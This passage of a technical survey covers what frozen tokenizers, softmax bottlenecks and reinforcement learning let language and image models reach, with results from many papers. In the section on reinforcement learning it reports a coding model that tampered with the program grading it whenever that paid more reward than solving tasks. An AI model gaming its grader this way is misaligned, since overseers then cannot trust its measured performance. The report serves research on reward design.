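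Proving that a target is unreachable requires either an exhaustive search or a mathematical bound. For example, bins that end at 0.996 cannot produce 1.2, and the bound shows this without a search.

### Fine-tuning on the tokens found

Once a search has found good tokens, the developer can fine-tune the upstream model to emit them. Training on these tokens instead of the encoder's keeps the model from learning the encoder's mistakes.

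A reasonable first test is to train the model on a handful of examples. If it learns to reproduce them, its weights can express those sequences, though it may only have memorized them. If it also succeeds on new prompts, it has learned something more general. If it reproduces the examples but fails on new prompts, more varied data may help.

If the model can't reproduce even one sequence, a frozen output layer may be the cause. In the notation used earlier, token k can be the single most probable token only if some vector h satisfies (wₖ − wⱼ)·h > 0 for every other token j. Linear programming can determine whether such a vector exists. If none exists, training the layers below will never make token k the top choice. If one exists, the cause may be the layers below or the training itself.

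The tokens from a search can be awkward labels. When Kubaty and colleagues ran their search twice from slightly different starting points, the two results had the same PSNR but agreed on only 55% of positions. A model that has to learn an arbitrary choice among many equally good sequences has a harder task. They therefore added a penalty for tokens that a pretrained generator considered unlikely:

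ℓ(s) + (λ/n)·(−log₂ p(s))

Here n is the number of tokens, p(s) is the generator's probability for the whole sequence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. After 100 epochs, a generator trained on these tokens had an FID of 5.77 against the training images, compared with 6.90 for one trained on the usual tokens. The advantage was smaller against held-out images, and by that measure it had disappeared after 300 epochs (6.09 versus 6.03). These generators were trained from scratch, so the experiment is better evidence about the labels than about how much fine-tuning can change a trained model.

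### Reinforcement learning on the decoded output

Reinforcement learning needs no target tokens, only a way to score the decoded output. If it succeeds, that is strong evidence that the frozen vocabulary can express the behaviour, as when X-Omni learned to render long texts through a fixed decoder. A flat reward curve is only weak evidence that the behaviour is out of reach, because the model may just produce it too rarely to learn from. Starting from the fine-tuned model makes successes more frequent. If the search has already found good tokens and reinforcement learning still fails, the vocabulary is not the cause.

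A rising reward can also mislead. Lao Beyer and colleagues changed an image's pixels directly to raise its CLIP score. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.59, but the score from a second model, SigLIP, barely moved, from −16.2 to −14.4. Searching over tokens raised the CLIP score only to 0.36 but raised SigLIP's to −0.3. The images that scored best on CLIP were the worse match for the text. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a similar problem in a coding task where the model could rewrite the program that graded it. The model first tried to tamper with the grader and failed, then learned to solve the tasks, and went back to tampering once that raised its reward more than further improvement did. A developer should therefore judge success with a measure that was not used in training.

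### Sampling what prompts can reach

A different kind of test keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompts. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control system. It begins with an opening x₀, and the user then supplies inputs u₀, u₁ and so on from a set U. After t turns, a scorer converts the model's latest output into a measurement yₜ, such as the formality of a text on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the reachable set as

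R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. A single odd opening could empty this set, so in practice a value only needs to be reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings.

To estimate the reachable set for one opening, they divide the scale into N bins, run m conversations with randomly drawn inputs and record which bins the outputs land in. If a random conversation lands in some bin with probability at least p, the chance that all m conversations miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below δ requires

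m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works.

With 10 bins of formality and both p and δ at 5%, the formula gives 104 conversations. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, about 40 were enough. The formula gives far larger numbers for rare outputs, about 5.3 million conversations if p is one in a million.

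The controllable set also requires a sample of openings, and their number k must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε·δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the permitted error in the estimated set and δ′ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With α at 10% and the other two at 5%, this gives 57 openings. However, 104 conversations leave a 5% chance of error at each opening, and over 57 openings the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 5%. To restore it to 95%, the formulas require roughly 60 openings with 200 conversations each, or about 12,000 conversations in total.

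In the formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story at a given level of formality. If the story missed that level, they replied with its score and told the model whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe Gemma3-4B's controllable set as "barely half the output range". When the first request included five sample texts labelled with their formality, Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale with the same weights.

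Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate the result when they describe the missing half as certified unreachable and write that such certificates do not depend on any particular distribution of prompts. A value outside the controllable set may still be reachable from many openings, and an empty bin may only mean that random inputs reach it less than 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues limit their guarantee to the chosen inputs, openings and scorer, and their result with five examples shows how much the inputs matter.

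These sets also differ from what training can reach. A language model's tokens can spell any text, so the decoder's reachable set already included stories at every level of formality. Gemma3-4B failed without examples because of how it chose tokens, which training can change. Prompting can therefore prove that an output is reachable, but its failure is weak evidence about what post-training could achieve.

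A model can also cover a range of outputs without following instructions about which to produce. Two image generators in the study, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of their images correlated at less than 0.1 with what the prompt requested.

### Distance, tolerance and the size of the search

The result of any of these tests depends on the distance measure. For one of the twelve tokenizers that Kubaty and colleagues tested, the search improved PSNR by 1.28 decibels but worsened the FID of the reconstructions by 10%. With LlamaGen's tokenizer, the search smoothed away fine texture such as feathers, leaving a median of 54% of the original's finest detail. An extra term in the loss raised this to 74% but sacrificed some pixel accuracy. For agents, *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) argues that close reconstruction of the actions can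 be the wrong aim, and proposes preserving the set of states the agent can reach.

Whether a target is reachable also depends on the tolerance. With outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1, the target 0.45 is reachable to within 0.05 but not to within 0.01. The right tolerance depends on the task, but a tolerance of zero would make almost every continuous target unreachable, and a very loose one would let useless outputs pass.

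A grid of 256 tokens from a codebook of 16,384 allows about 10¹⁰⁷⁹ sequences, far too many to try one by one. *Stacked Quantizers for Compositional Vector Compression* (2014) explains that finding the best combination is NP-hard even when the decoder only adds up codewords from several codebooks, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. In practice, people settle for a good combination. *The Faiss library* (2024), which documents a widely used vector-search toolkit, warns that choosing one codeword at a time tends to get stuck in local minima. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial sequences at each step instead of one. In *Qinco2* (2025), Vallaeys, Muckley and colleagues widened the beam from 32 candidates to 64 and doubled the number of codewords considered for each. The same trained decoder's error on a standard set of image descriptors fell from 0.85 to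 0.82, and a longer search might lower it further.

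## Language models that write text

A developer rarely needs to search for the tokens that produce a given text, because anyone can write them down. Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter, two for "é" and four for most emoji. A vocabulary with a token for every byte value is complete, since the model can produce any text by emitting the tokens for its bytes in order. The decoder only joins the pieces, so the distortion floor is zero for every text that fits within the length limit.

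Most vocabularies contain far more than 256 tokens, because writing one byte at a time is slow. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on unusual token sequences, describes the common method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly adds a new token for a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. The method never removes a token, so the single bytes remain however large the vocabulary grows. A model may therefore be able to write "cat" as one token, as "c" and "at", or as three letters. Training uses the tokenizer's own split, but models can also read and write other splits, and they do so more often as their output gets longer.

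Some language models cannot write every possible text. Older tokenizers often list words or characters and have no byte tokens to fall back on. If such a list lacks a rare Chinese character, the tokenizer replaces the character with an "unknown" token, and the model cannot write that character.

Software can also mask a token by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero. Developers do this to keep a model from emitting reserved control tokens, or to force its output into a fixed format. Masking one ordinary token rarely prevents a model from writing a particular text, because the model can usually spell the same characters with smaller tokens.

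Length limits also exclude some texts. By the capacity bound, 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 can encode at most about 8,000 random bytes, so a model limited to 4,096 tokens cannot write most longer random strings until a developer raises the limit.

### Counting letters

Tokens can make a task difficult even when the right answer is easy to write. *Weird Re-Tokenization* reproduces an example from 2024 in which a model received 29 copies of the letter "i" followed by a space. The model answered that there were 30 and wrote out 30 of them. This probably happened because tokenizers merge runs of letters into longer tokens, so the model receives a few index numbers and can count the letters only if it has learned how many each number stands for.

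Models learn something about spelling. *Weird Re-Tokenization* cites evidence that early layers can recover a word from its separate letters, and that splitting the input more finely improves results on some tasks without any training. A model can also avoid the problem by spelling out a word with one token per letter before counting its letters, or by running a short program. Post-training can teach both methods. A single error from 2024 doesn't show how often current models miscount.

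### The softmax bottleneck

A complete vocabulary guarantees that the right tokens exist, but the output layer may still be unable to give them the right probabilities. Consider a model with three tokens whose hidden state h is a single number. If the tokens' output vectors are −1, 0 and 1, their scores are −h, 0 and h, and their probabilities are

p₁ = e⁻ʰ/Z, p₂ = 1/Z, p₃ = eʰ/Z, where Z = e⁻ʰ + 1 + eʰ

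The middle token lies halfway between the others, so, like "seven" in the earlier example, it can never be strictly the most likely. Multiplying the outer two probabilities also cancels the exponentials, so every distribution this model can produce satisfies

p₁ × p₃ = p₂²

Suppose the three tokens are "left", "straight" and "right", and the correct probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The left side of the equation is 0.2025 and the right side is 0.01, so no value of h gives this distribution. The usual training loss is lowest at h = 0, where the model gives "straight" a probability of 1/3 instead of 0.10. The loss stays about 0.22 bits per token above the ideal, however much data the model is trained on.

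Real words can produce the same pattern. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses "king", "queen", "woman" and "man", whose vectors form a rough parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the vectors for "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", and so

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

The model could not make "king" and "woman" both likely while keeping "queen" and "man" both unlikely.

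*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states the general rule in terms of a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the rank exceeds d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state, no setting of the weights can match the true distribution in every context.

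Adding dimensions quickly loosens the limit. If the three vectors are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the scores are −h₁, h₂ and h₁. The model can then give the three tokens any positive probabilities that sum to 1, including the previously impossible distribution above, which it produces when h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≈ −1.5.

Tokens that can never rank first are rare. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, they ran a fast search for a hidden state that would rank it first, then used an exact method to settle the cases where the search failed. Every token could rank first in the language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT. Some tokens could not in 13 translation models, all from one collection with 512-dimensional hidden states, but most of these tokens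 were stray characters or fragments. Only two were word stems, and the models could still produce those words using other tokens.

These models are old and small by current standards, and the problem should become rarer as hidden states grow. Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 with random output vectors once the hidden state has more than about 30 dimensions, and large language models have thousands. But trained vectors are not random, and the translation models with blocked tokens had far more than 30 dimensions.

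### The gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the output layer does more harm during training than by limiting what a model can express. They prove that two dimensions are enough for any token to rank first, whatever the vocabulary size, if the output vectors are well chosen. For example, if the vectors are spaced around a circle, a hidden state that points towards one of them gives its token the highest score.

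During training, the loss produces one correction per token, equal to the token's predicted probability minus 1 if it is the correct token and minus 0 otherwise. The layers below receive only a compressed version:

gradient for h = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here W holds the output vectors, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer. The compression reduces V numbers, one per token, to d numbers. If the middle token is correct in the three-token model at h = 0, the corrections are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by −1, 0 and 1 and adding the results gives zero, so that example does not change the layers below.

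In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, Godey and Artzi found that the compression discards 95–99% of the gradient's length. The surviving part is longer than the remaining 1–5%, because it is at right angles to the discarded part. It has 31% of the gradient's length when the discarded part has 95%, and 14% when the discarded part has 99%. While the output vectors stay fixed, no change in the hidden state could produce any of the discarded score changes anyway.

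To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi built eight models with about 2 billion parameters and the same internal layers, but with output layers narrowed to different widths, from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer reached the final loss of the narrowest with a sixteenth of the data. But narrowing the layer also limits which distributions the model can express, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

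A second experiment used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. Weights that solve this task exist at any vocabulary size. A model with 576-dimensional hidden states learned the task with small vocabularies, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate tested. This is good evidence that a model can fail to learn a pattern it is able to represent. But every vocabulary had the same amount of training data, so each token appeared about 300 times in the largest vocabulary, compared with 40,000 times in the smallest. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each token.

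Both experiments trained models from scratch, and neither measured how much the compression slows the fine-tuning of a finished model.

### Freezing or training the output layer

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If they add these matrices only to the inner layers, the output layer stays frozen. In the three-token model, this fine-tuning could change h, but p₁ × p₃ would still equal p₂², so the middle token could never rank first.

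Training the output layer as well can change which tokens the limit affects, but the limit remains. If training shifts the middle token's vector from 0 to 2, that token can rank first, but the token at 1 now lies between the other two and no longer can. Grivas and colleagues explain that for a given number of tokens and dimensions, new weights change which rankings are possible but not how many. With three distinct vectors in one dimension, only two of the six rankings can occur, wherever the vectors lie. Training can still help by shifting the restriction to tokens that matter less.

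Some output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. A bias of −1.5 on the middle token makes the distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) possible at h = 0. The rule then becomes p₁ × p₃ ≈ 20 × p₂², which excludes other distributions, such as three equal probabilities.

Another advantage of training the output layer is that its weights receive their corrections before the compression. But in many models, the input and output share one table, so training the output vectors also changes how the model represents input tokens.

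A model that can't make a particular token its top choice may still be able to write the same text with other tokens. For example, it may write "seven" with smaller tokens if training makes them likely enough.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check provides the reward, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program's tests. This training makes models much more reliable at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only "sharpens" the models by making answers they could already produce more likely.

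The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. Researchers therefore treat pass@k for large k as a rough measure of the range of problems a model can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.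 In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

The base model's correct answers were not all lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to 25 very hard but solvable problems from a school mathematics benchmark and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found, on two problems, that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by a trained model. They concluded that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning, but a comparison on two problems is weak support for such a general conclusion.

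In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues tracked individual questions instead of averages. With up to thousands of attempts per question, a model called ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight pairs of models in the study, although in several pairs the difference was only a few questions.

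Post-training can make a model much more reliable without changing the range of problems it can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every question.

The limit in these studies is on how likely the model is to produce a text. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out that a softmax without masks gives every token a positive probability, so the base model could already produce every text that the vocabulary and length limit allow. RLVR cannot add a text to that set. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

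Sampling settings can give some texts zero probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and drops the rest. Which tokens it drops depends on the model's predictions, so training can bring them back.

### Why the range shrinks

Making correct answers more likely does not by itself reduce the range. In an idealized update, each answer y with reward R(y) of 0 or 1 goes from probability q(y) to

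π(y) = q(y)·exp(β·R(y)) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the update and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The update raises the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. If correct answers start with a total probability of 1%, setting β = 5 raises that total to about 60%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that pass@k cannot fall under this update for any k.

In practice, training uses only a few attempts per problem and changes weights that all problems share. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model finds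 most often.

Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers earned a reward of −1, so the model could still learn from these problems by making those answers less likely.

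They also developed a method that gives most weight to such problems. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest improvement, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on a 30-question competition, where it amounts to three more questions solved. Small tests can also exaggerate declines. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening "decisive", but the drop it reports in pass@64, from 0.667 to 0.633, is what one fewer solved problem would cause on a 30-question test.

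### When training finds new solutions

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the starting model almost never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for puzzles in a language invented for the study. The starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards alone. The researchers then rewarded it for each test case a program passed, and switched back to pass-or-fail rewards once it had made some progress. For about 450 further steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then improved suddenly and went on to solve all of them.

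This is hard to describe usefully as mere sharpening, even though the starting model gave every one of those programs a positive probability. The result also shows how much depends on the reward, because training failed with a different reward but the same vocabulary and starting model.

Other controlled experiments found no new strategies. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways, then used reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forwards-only version and 50% for the backwards-only version. The version trained on both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. None of the versions developed a new method, but the training penalized large departures from the starting model, which may have made this less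 likely. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports near-zero accuracy after reinforcement learning on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

Combining familiar steps seems easier for a model than inventing new ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model could build expressions with structures it had not seen in training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that using reinforcement learning to make a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve creates reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

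Both sides can describe the same change differently. If a solution needs ten independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds in about 60%. One side can say that training only made each step more reliable, and the other that the model now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before.

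Demonstrations can help when the model's own attempts contain nothing to reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a few worked solutions from a teacher. They chose problems at or just beyond the model's current range for these solutions. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, this gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

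Suppose a particular proof takes 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The model will write that proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts, far too rarely for reinforcement learning to find it by chance. Fine-tuning can use one written copy of the proof, so the model doesn't have to produce it first. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 0.99, the model will write the proof about once in seven attempts, using the same vocabulary.

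## Image generators with a frozen tokenizer

A language model with a complete vocabulary can represent any text, but few pictures have a token sequence that reproduces them exactly. A frozen image tokenizer is good enough if its decoded images keep the details people care about. Text and faces are a hard test because a few wrong pixels can make a word unreadable or make a face look like someone else's.

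### How much text and facial detail survives

Wu and colleagues built *TokBench* to measure how well text and faces are preserved when a tokenizer encodes and decodes an image. The text set contains 76,126 words in 6,000 images, including street scenes, receipts and infographics. The face set contains 17,700 faces in everyday photographs.

A word counts as preserved only if text-recognition software reads every character correctly, including capitals. A more lenient score gives partial credit:

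1 − D / max(l, l̂)

Here D is the number of single-character edits that separate the recognized word from the true one, and l and l̂ are their lengths. If the software reads "HOTEL" as "HOTEI", the word fails the strict test but scores 0.8 on the lenient one. For faces, a recognition network converts the original and the reconstruction into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical faces.

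The table gives results at 512 by 512 pixels, where letters are about 5 to 10 pixels across in small words, 10 to 15 in medium words, and more than 15 in large words. Small faces are about 25 to 50 pixels across, and large ones more than 100. SDXL and FLUX.1 are diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Their tokenizers output continuous numbers instead of codewords.

| Tokenizer | Type | Pixels per position | Words preserved (small / medium / large) | Face similarity (small / medium / large) |
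|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | – | – | 92.5% / 98.2% / 98.9% | 0.95 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| VQGAN | Discrete | 16 × 16 | 0.2% / 0.8% / 17.5% | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.37 |
| LlamaGen | Discrete | 16 × 16 | 0.7% / 3.9% / 40.4% | 0.11 / 0.17 / 0.48 |
| UniTok | Discrete | 16 × 16 | 17.3% / 51.9% / 81.2% | 0.22 / 0.36 / 0.74 |
| LlamaGen, finer grid | Discrete | 8 × 8 | 12.1% / 56.7% / 88.9% | 0.28 / 0.49 / 0.83 |
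| Open-MAGVIT2, finer grid | Discrete | 8 × 8 | 20.7% / 70.4% / 90.7% | 0.35 / 0.58 / 0.88 |
| SDXL | Continuous | 8 × 8 | 16.5% / 62.9% / 91.2% | 0.31 / 0.54 / 0.87 |
| FLUX.1 | Continuous | 8 × 8 | 70.3% / 94.6% / 98.0% | 0.71 / 0.89 / 0.98 |

The limited number of codewords helps explain why small words fare so badly. In LlamaGen's usual design, one token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which can span three of the smallest letters. There are 17,576 three-letter strings but only 16,384 codewords, so one token could not identify every combination, even if it recorded nothing about font, colour or position. Neighbouring tokens can supply some of the missing information, but they also have to encode the letters in their own squares.

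Quantization is only part of the problem. Open-MAGVIT2's finer-grid discrete tokenizer does better than SDXL's continuous one on small and medium words. UniTok, which keeps the coarse grid but uses several codebooks at each position, also slightly outperforms SDXL on small words.

A comparison of video tokenizers isolates the effect of quantization better. NVIDIA's Cosmos family includes a discrete and a continuous tokenizer with the same architecture and the same reduction in resolution. At 480 pixels, the discrete version preserved 31.6% of words and the continuous version 46.3%. Average face similarity was 0.61 for the discrete version and 0.76 for the continuous one.

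General measures of image quality can favor a tokenizer that preserves less text. At 256 by 256 pixels, UniTok preserved 44.6% of words and VA-VAE, a continuous tokenizer, preserved 37.0%. But VA-VAE had the higher PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, at 22.9 decibels against 21.2 for UniTok.

### Training a tokenizer to keep text and faces

As described earlier, Yue and colleagues added text and face losses to the training of their tokenizer, InsightTok. Before training, detection software marks the text in about 4 million images and the faces in about 8 million. During training, the same regions are cut from the original image and its reconstruction and passed through a recognition network. For text, the added loss is

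L = Σₙ (aₙ/a) · (1/5) Σₗ ‖Fₗ(rₙ) − Fₗ(r̂ₙ)‖² / (HₗWₗ)

Here rₙ is the nth text region in the original and r̂ₙ is its reconstruction. Fₗ is the output of one of five layers in the recognition network, and Hₗ and Wₗ are that layer's height and width. The weight aₙ/a is the region's share of the image area. The face loss works the same way, except that software first rotates and scales each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth line up with a template.

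The area weights stop tiny words from dominating training. Without them, the tokenizer preserved slightly more words, 55.2% instead of 53.1%, but reconstructed the rest of the image less well, with FID rising from 0.69 to 1.11 and PSNR falling by 1.2 decibels. With the weights, PSNR was almost the same as for a tokenizer trained without the new losses.

Each loss improved only what it measured. In a smaller version of the experiment, the text loss alone raised the share of preserved words from 23.5% to 41.4% and left face similarity at 0.27. The face loss alone raised face similarity to 0.37 but did not improve text preservation. If a tokenizer's builder does not include a loss for musical notation or circuit diagrams, there is little reason to expect the text and face losses to preserve them.

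Enlarging the codebook from 16,384 to 65,536 codewords without the new losses raised the share of preserved words by about 5 percentage points, while adding the losses at the original size raised it by 22. Yue and colleagues report that their tokenizer preserves 53% of words at 0.055 bits per pixel, while SDXL's preserves 57% at 2 bits per pixel. SDXL's bit count assumes that every continuous number carries 32 useful bits, which is probably far too many, but the comparison still suggests that older discrete tokenizers used their capacity poorly.

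Small text remains difficult. InsightTok preserves only 16.4% of small words, though that is about 25 times LlamaGen's share. FLUX.1's continuous tokenizer preserves 70%.

These improvements carry over to generated images. The generator trained on InsightTok's tokens drew clearer faces than the one trained on LlamaGen's with the same recipe, in addition to getting the higher text score described earlier. Yue and colleagues asked both for group portraits of up to twenty people and used a recognition network to measure how clear the faces were. The InsightTok generator scored 23.33 and the LlamaGen one 22.29, a substantial difference given that all seven generators in the comparison scored between 22.09 and 23.70. The two scored about the same on general tests of whether images match their prompts.

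The generator that used LlamaGen's tokens scored 79.86% on text, even though the tokenizer preserves only 40% of large words. A score this high is possible because the scoring gives partial credit and because 300 characters on a blank 512-pixel image can each be about 20 pixels wide.

Some of the remaining errors come from the generator. In one image generated with LlamaGen's tokens, "choose" became "choese", which could be the fault of either the tokenizer or the generator. The same image included "You have feet in your head", with "head" in place of the prompt's "shoes". The letters were legible, so the generator had produced tokens for the wrong word.

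More tokens per image do not guarantee better text rendering either. Emu3, a generator with 8 billion parameters, uses 8,100 tokens per image on the finer 8-by-8 grid. It had the best face score of the seven but scored only 17.8% on text. Its training data may have contained too little text, since a generator that uses an eighth as many tokens did far better after training on synthetic pictures of text.

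### Reinforcement learning through a fixed decoder

X-Omni, the generator that Geng and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, has an unusual tokenizer. Its encoder and 16,384 codewords were trained on visual understanding, such as answering questions about images, instead of pixel reconstruction, so the tokens represent what is in the picture more than its exact pixels. The decoder is a version of FLUX.1 trained to generate images from these tokens.

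After supervised fine-tuning, X-Omni garbled text, distorted bodies and missed details of the prompt. Reinforcement learning on 180,000 prompts, 50,000 of which asked for text, corrected much of this. The final model scored 0.901 out of 1 on the English text task of OneIG-Bench. On LongText-Bench, which Geng and colleagues created for passages of up to about 50 words, it scored 0.900 in English and 0.814 in Chinese. Janus-Pro scored below 0.02 on both English tests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.857 on OneIG-Bench and 0.956 on LongText-Bench.

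Geng and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling, which generates several images with the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. During training, the average reward quickly passed the best-of-N result and kept rising, and the accuracy of the text gradually improved with it.

Training can beat selection on long text because it can combine what worked in different images, while selection has to take each image whole. Suppose a model writes each word correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 40 words of a passage right in about 1.5% of images, so the best of 16 images is perfect only about 21% of the time. If training raises the accuracy for each word to 99%, a single image is perfect about 67% of the time.

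Geng and colleagues point to a mismatch between the generator and the decoder. The decoder learned to produce images from tokens that the encoder had extracted from real images, but the generator's tokens contain mistakes and form combinations that the decoder never saw in training. Supervised fine-tuning never tests how the two work together. Reinforcement learning scores the finished image, so it favours tokens that the decoder handles well.

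The diffusion decoder also makes the task easier. It has learned what sharp letters, skin and fabric look like, so the tokens need only indicate which letters to draw and roughly where, without describing the edge of every stroke. The decoder fills in the rest with plausible detail. This detail may differ from the target image, so the distortion floor could be high when measured in pixels even if the words are legible.

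A decoder of this kind cannot supply missing content in the same way. If it receives only tokens that do not distinguish "Tuesday" from "Thursday", it can draw either word well but has no way to determine which one the user wanted. X-Omni's results show that its tokens preserve such differences well for text of ordinary size. The results are weak evidence about what the same training could do with LlamaGen's tokenizer, because Geng and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a different tokenizer or a plainer decoder.

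### Rewarding the generator for its pixels

VA-π, from Liao and colleagues, also trains the generator through a frozen decoder, but it needs no outside model to judge the images. It rewards the generator according to how well its tokens reconstruct a real photograph.

The ideal objective would be the probability that the whole system assigns to a real image I:

p(I) = Σₓ p(I|x)·π(x)

Here π(x) is the generator's probability for token sequence x, and p(I|x) is the probability of the image given those tokens. Nobody can add up this sum, because a 24-by-24 grid with 16,384 codewords has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ sequences. Liao and colleagues therefore use a standard lower bound:

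log p(I) ≥ E[log p(I|x)] − KL(q‖π)

The first term averages over sequences x drawn from q, the generator's token distribution when its context is the real image's tokens (teacher forcing). This term rewards good reconstruction. The second term penalizes any gap between q and π, the generator's distribution when its context is only its own earlier tokens.

One training step works as follows:

1. The frozen encoder converts a photograph into tokens. In some runs, the method replaces a share of them with random ones, so that the generator gets used to imperfect context.
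2. The generator reads these tokens and predicts the next token at every position.
3. The method samples eight complete sets of tokens from the predictions, and the frozen decoder turns each into an image.
4. Each image's reward is the negative of its pixel error plus its perceptual error, both measured against the photograph.
5. GRPO makes the better sets of tokens more likely. An ordinary next-token loss, which stands in for the second term of the bound, keeps the generator close to the real tokens.

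Because the context comes from a real image, the generator can predict all positions in a single pass instead of generating hundreds of tokens one at a time. Training took 20 minutes for the smaller LlamaGen-XL, compared with 149 minutes for a method that generated complete images and scored them with outside reward models.

The reconstruction reward lowered the FID of LlamaGen-XXL's images only when combined with the next-token loss. Together they reduced it from 14.36 to 7.65. The reward alone raised it to 38.63, while the next-token loss alone left it almost unchanged at 14.17. Liao and colleagues explain that the reward by itself lets the generator drift away from the token patterns it learned in pretraining.

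### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

Reinforcement learning is useful for reducing pixel error because the generator's choice of token is discrete, even though the error is a smooth function of the decoder's input. If the generator raises a token's score slightly, the choice usually stays the same and the image doesn't change. At some point the choice switches to another codeword and the image jumps. The derivative of the image with respect to the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so training can't use it to reduce the error.

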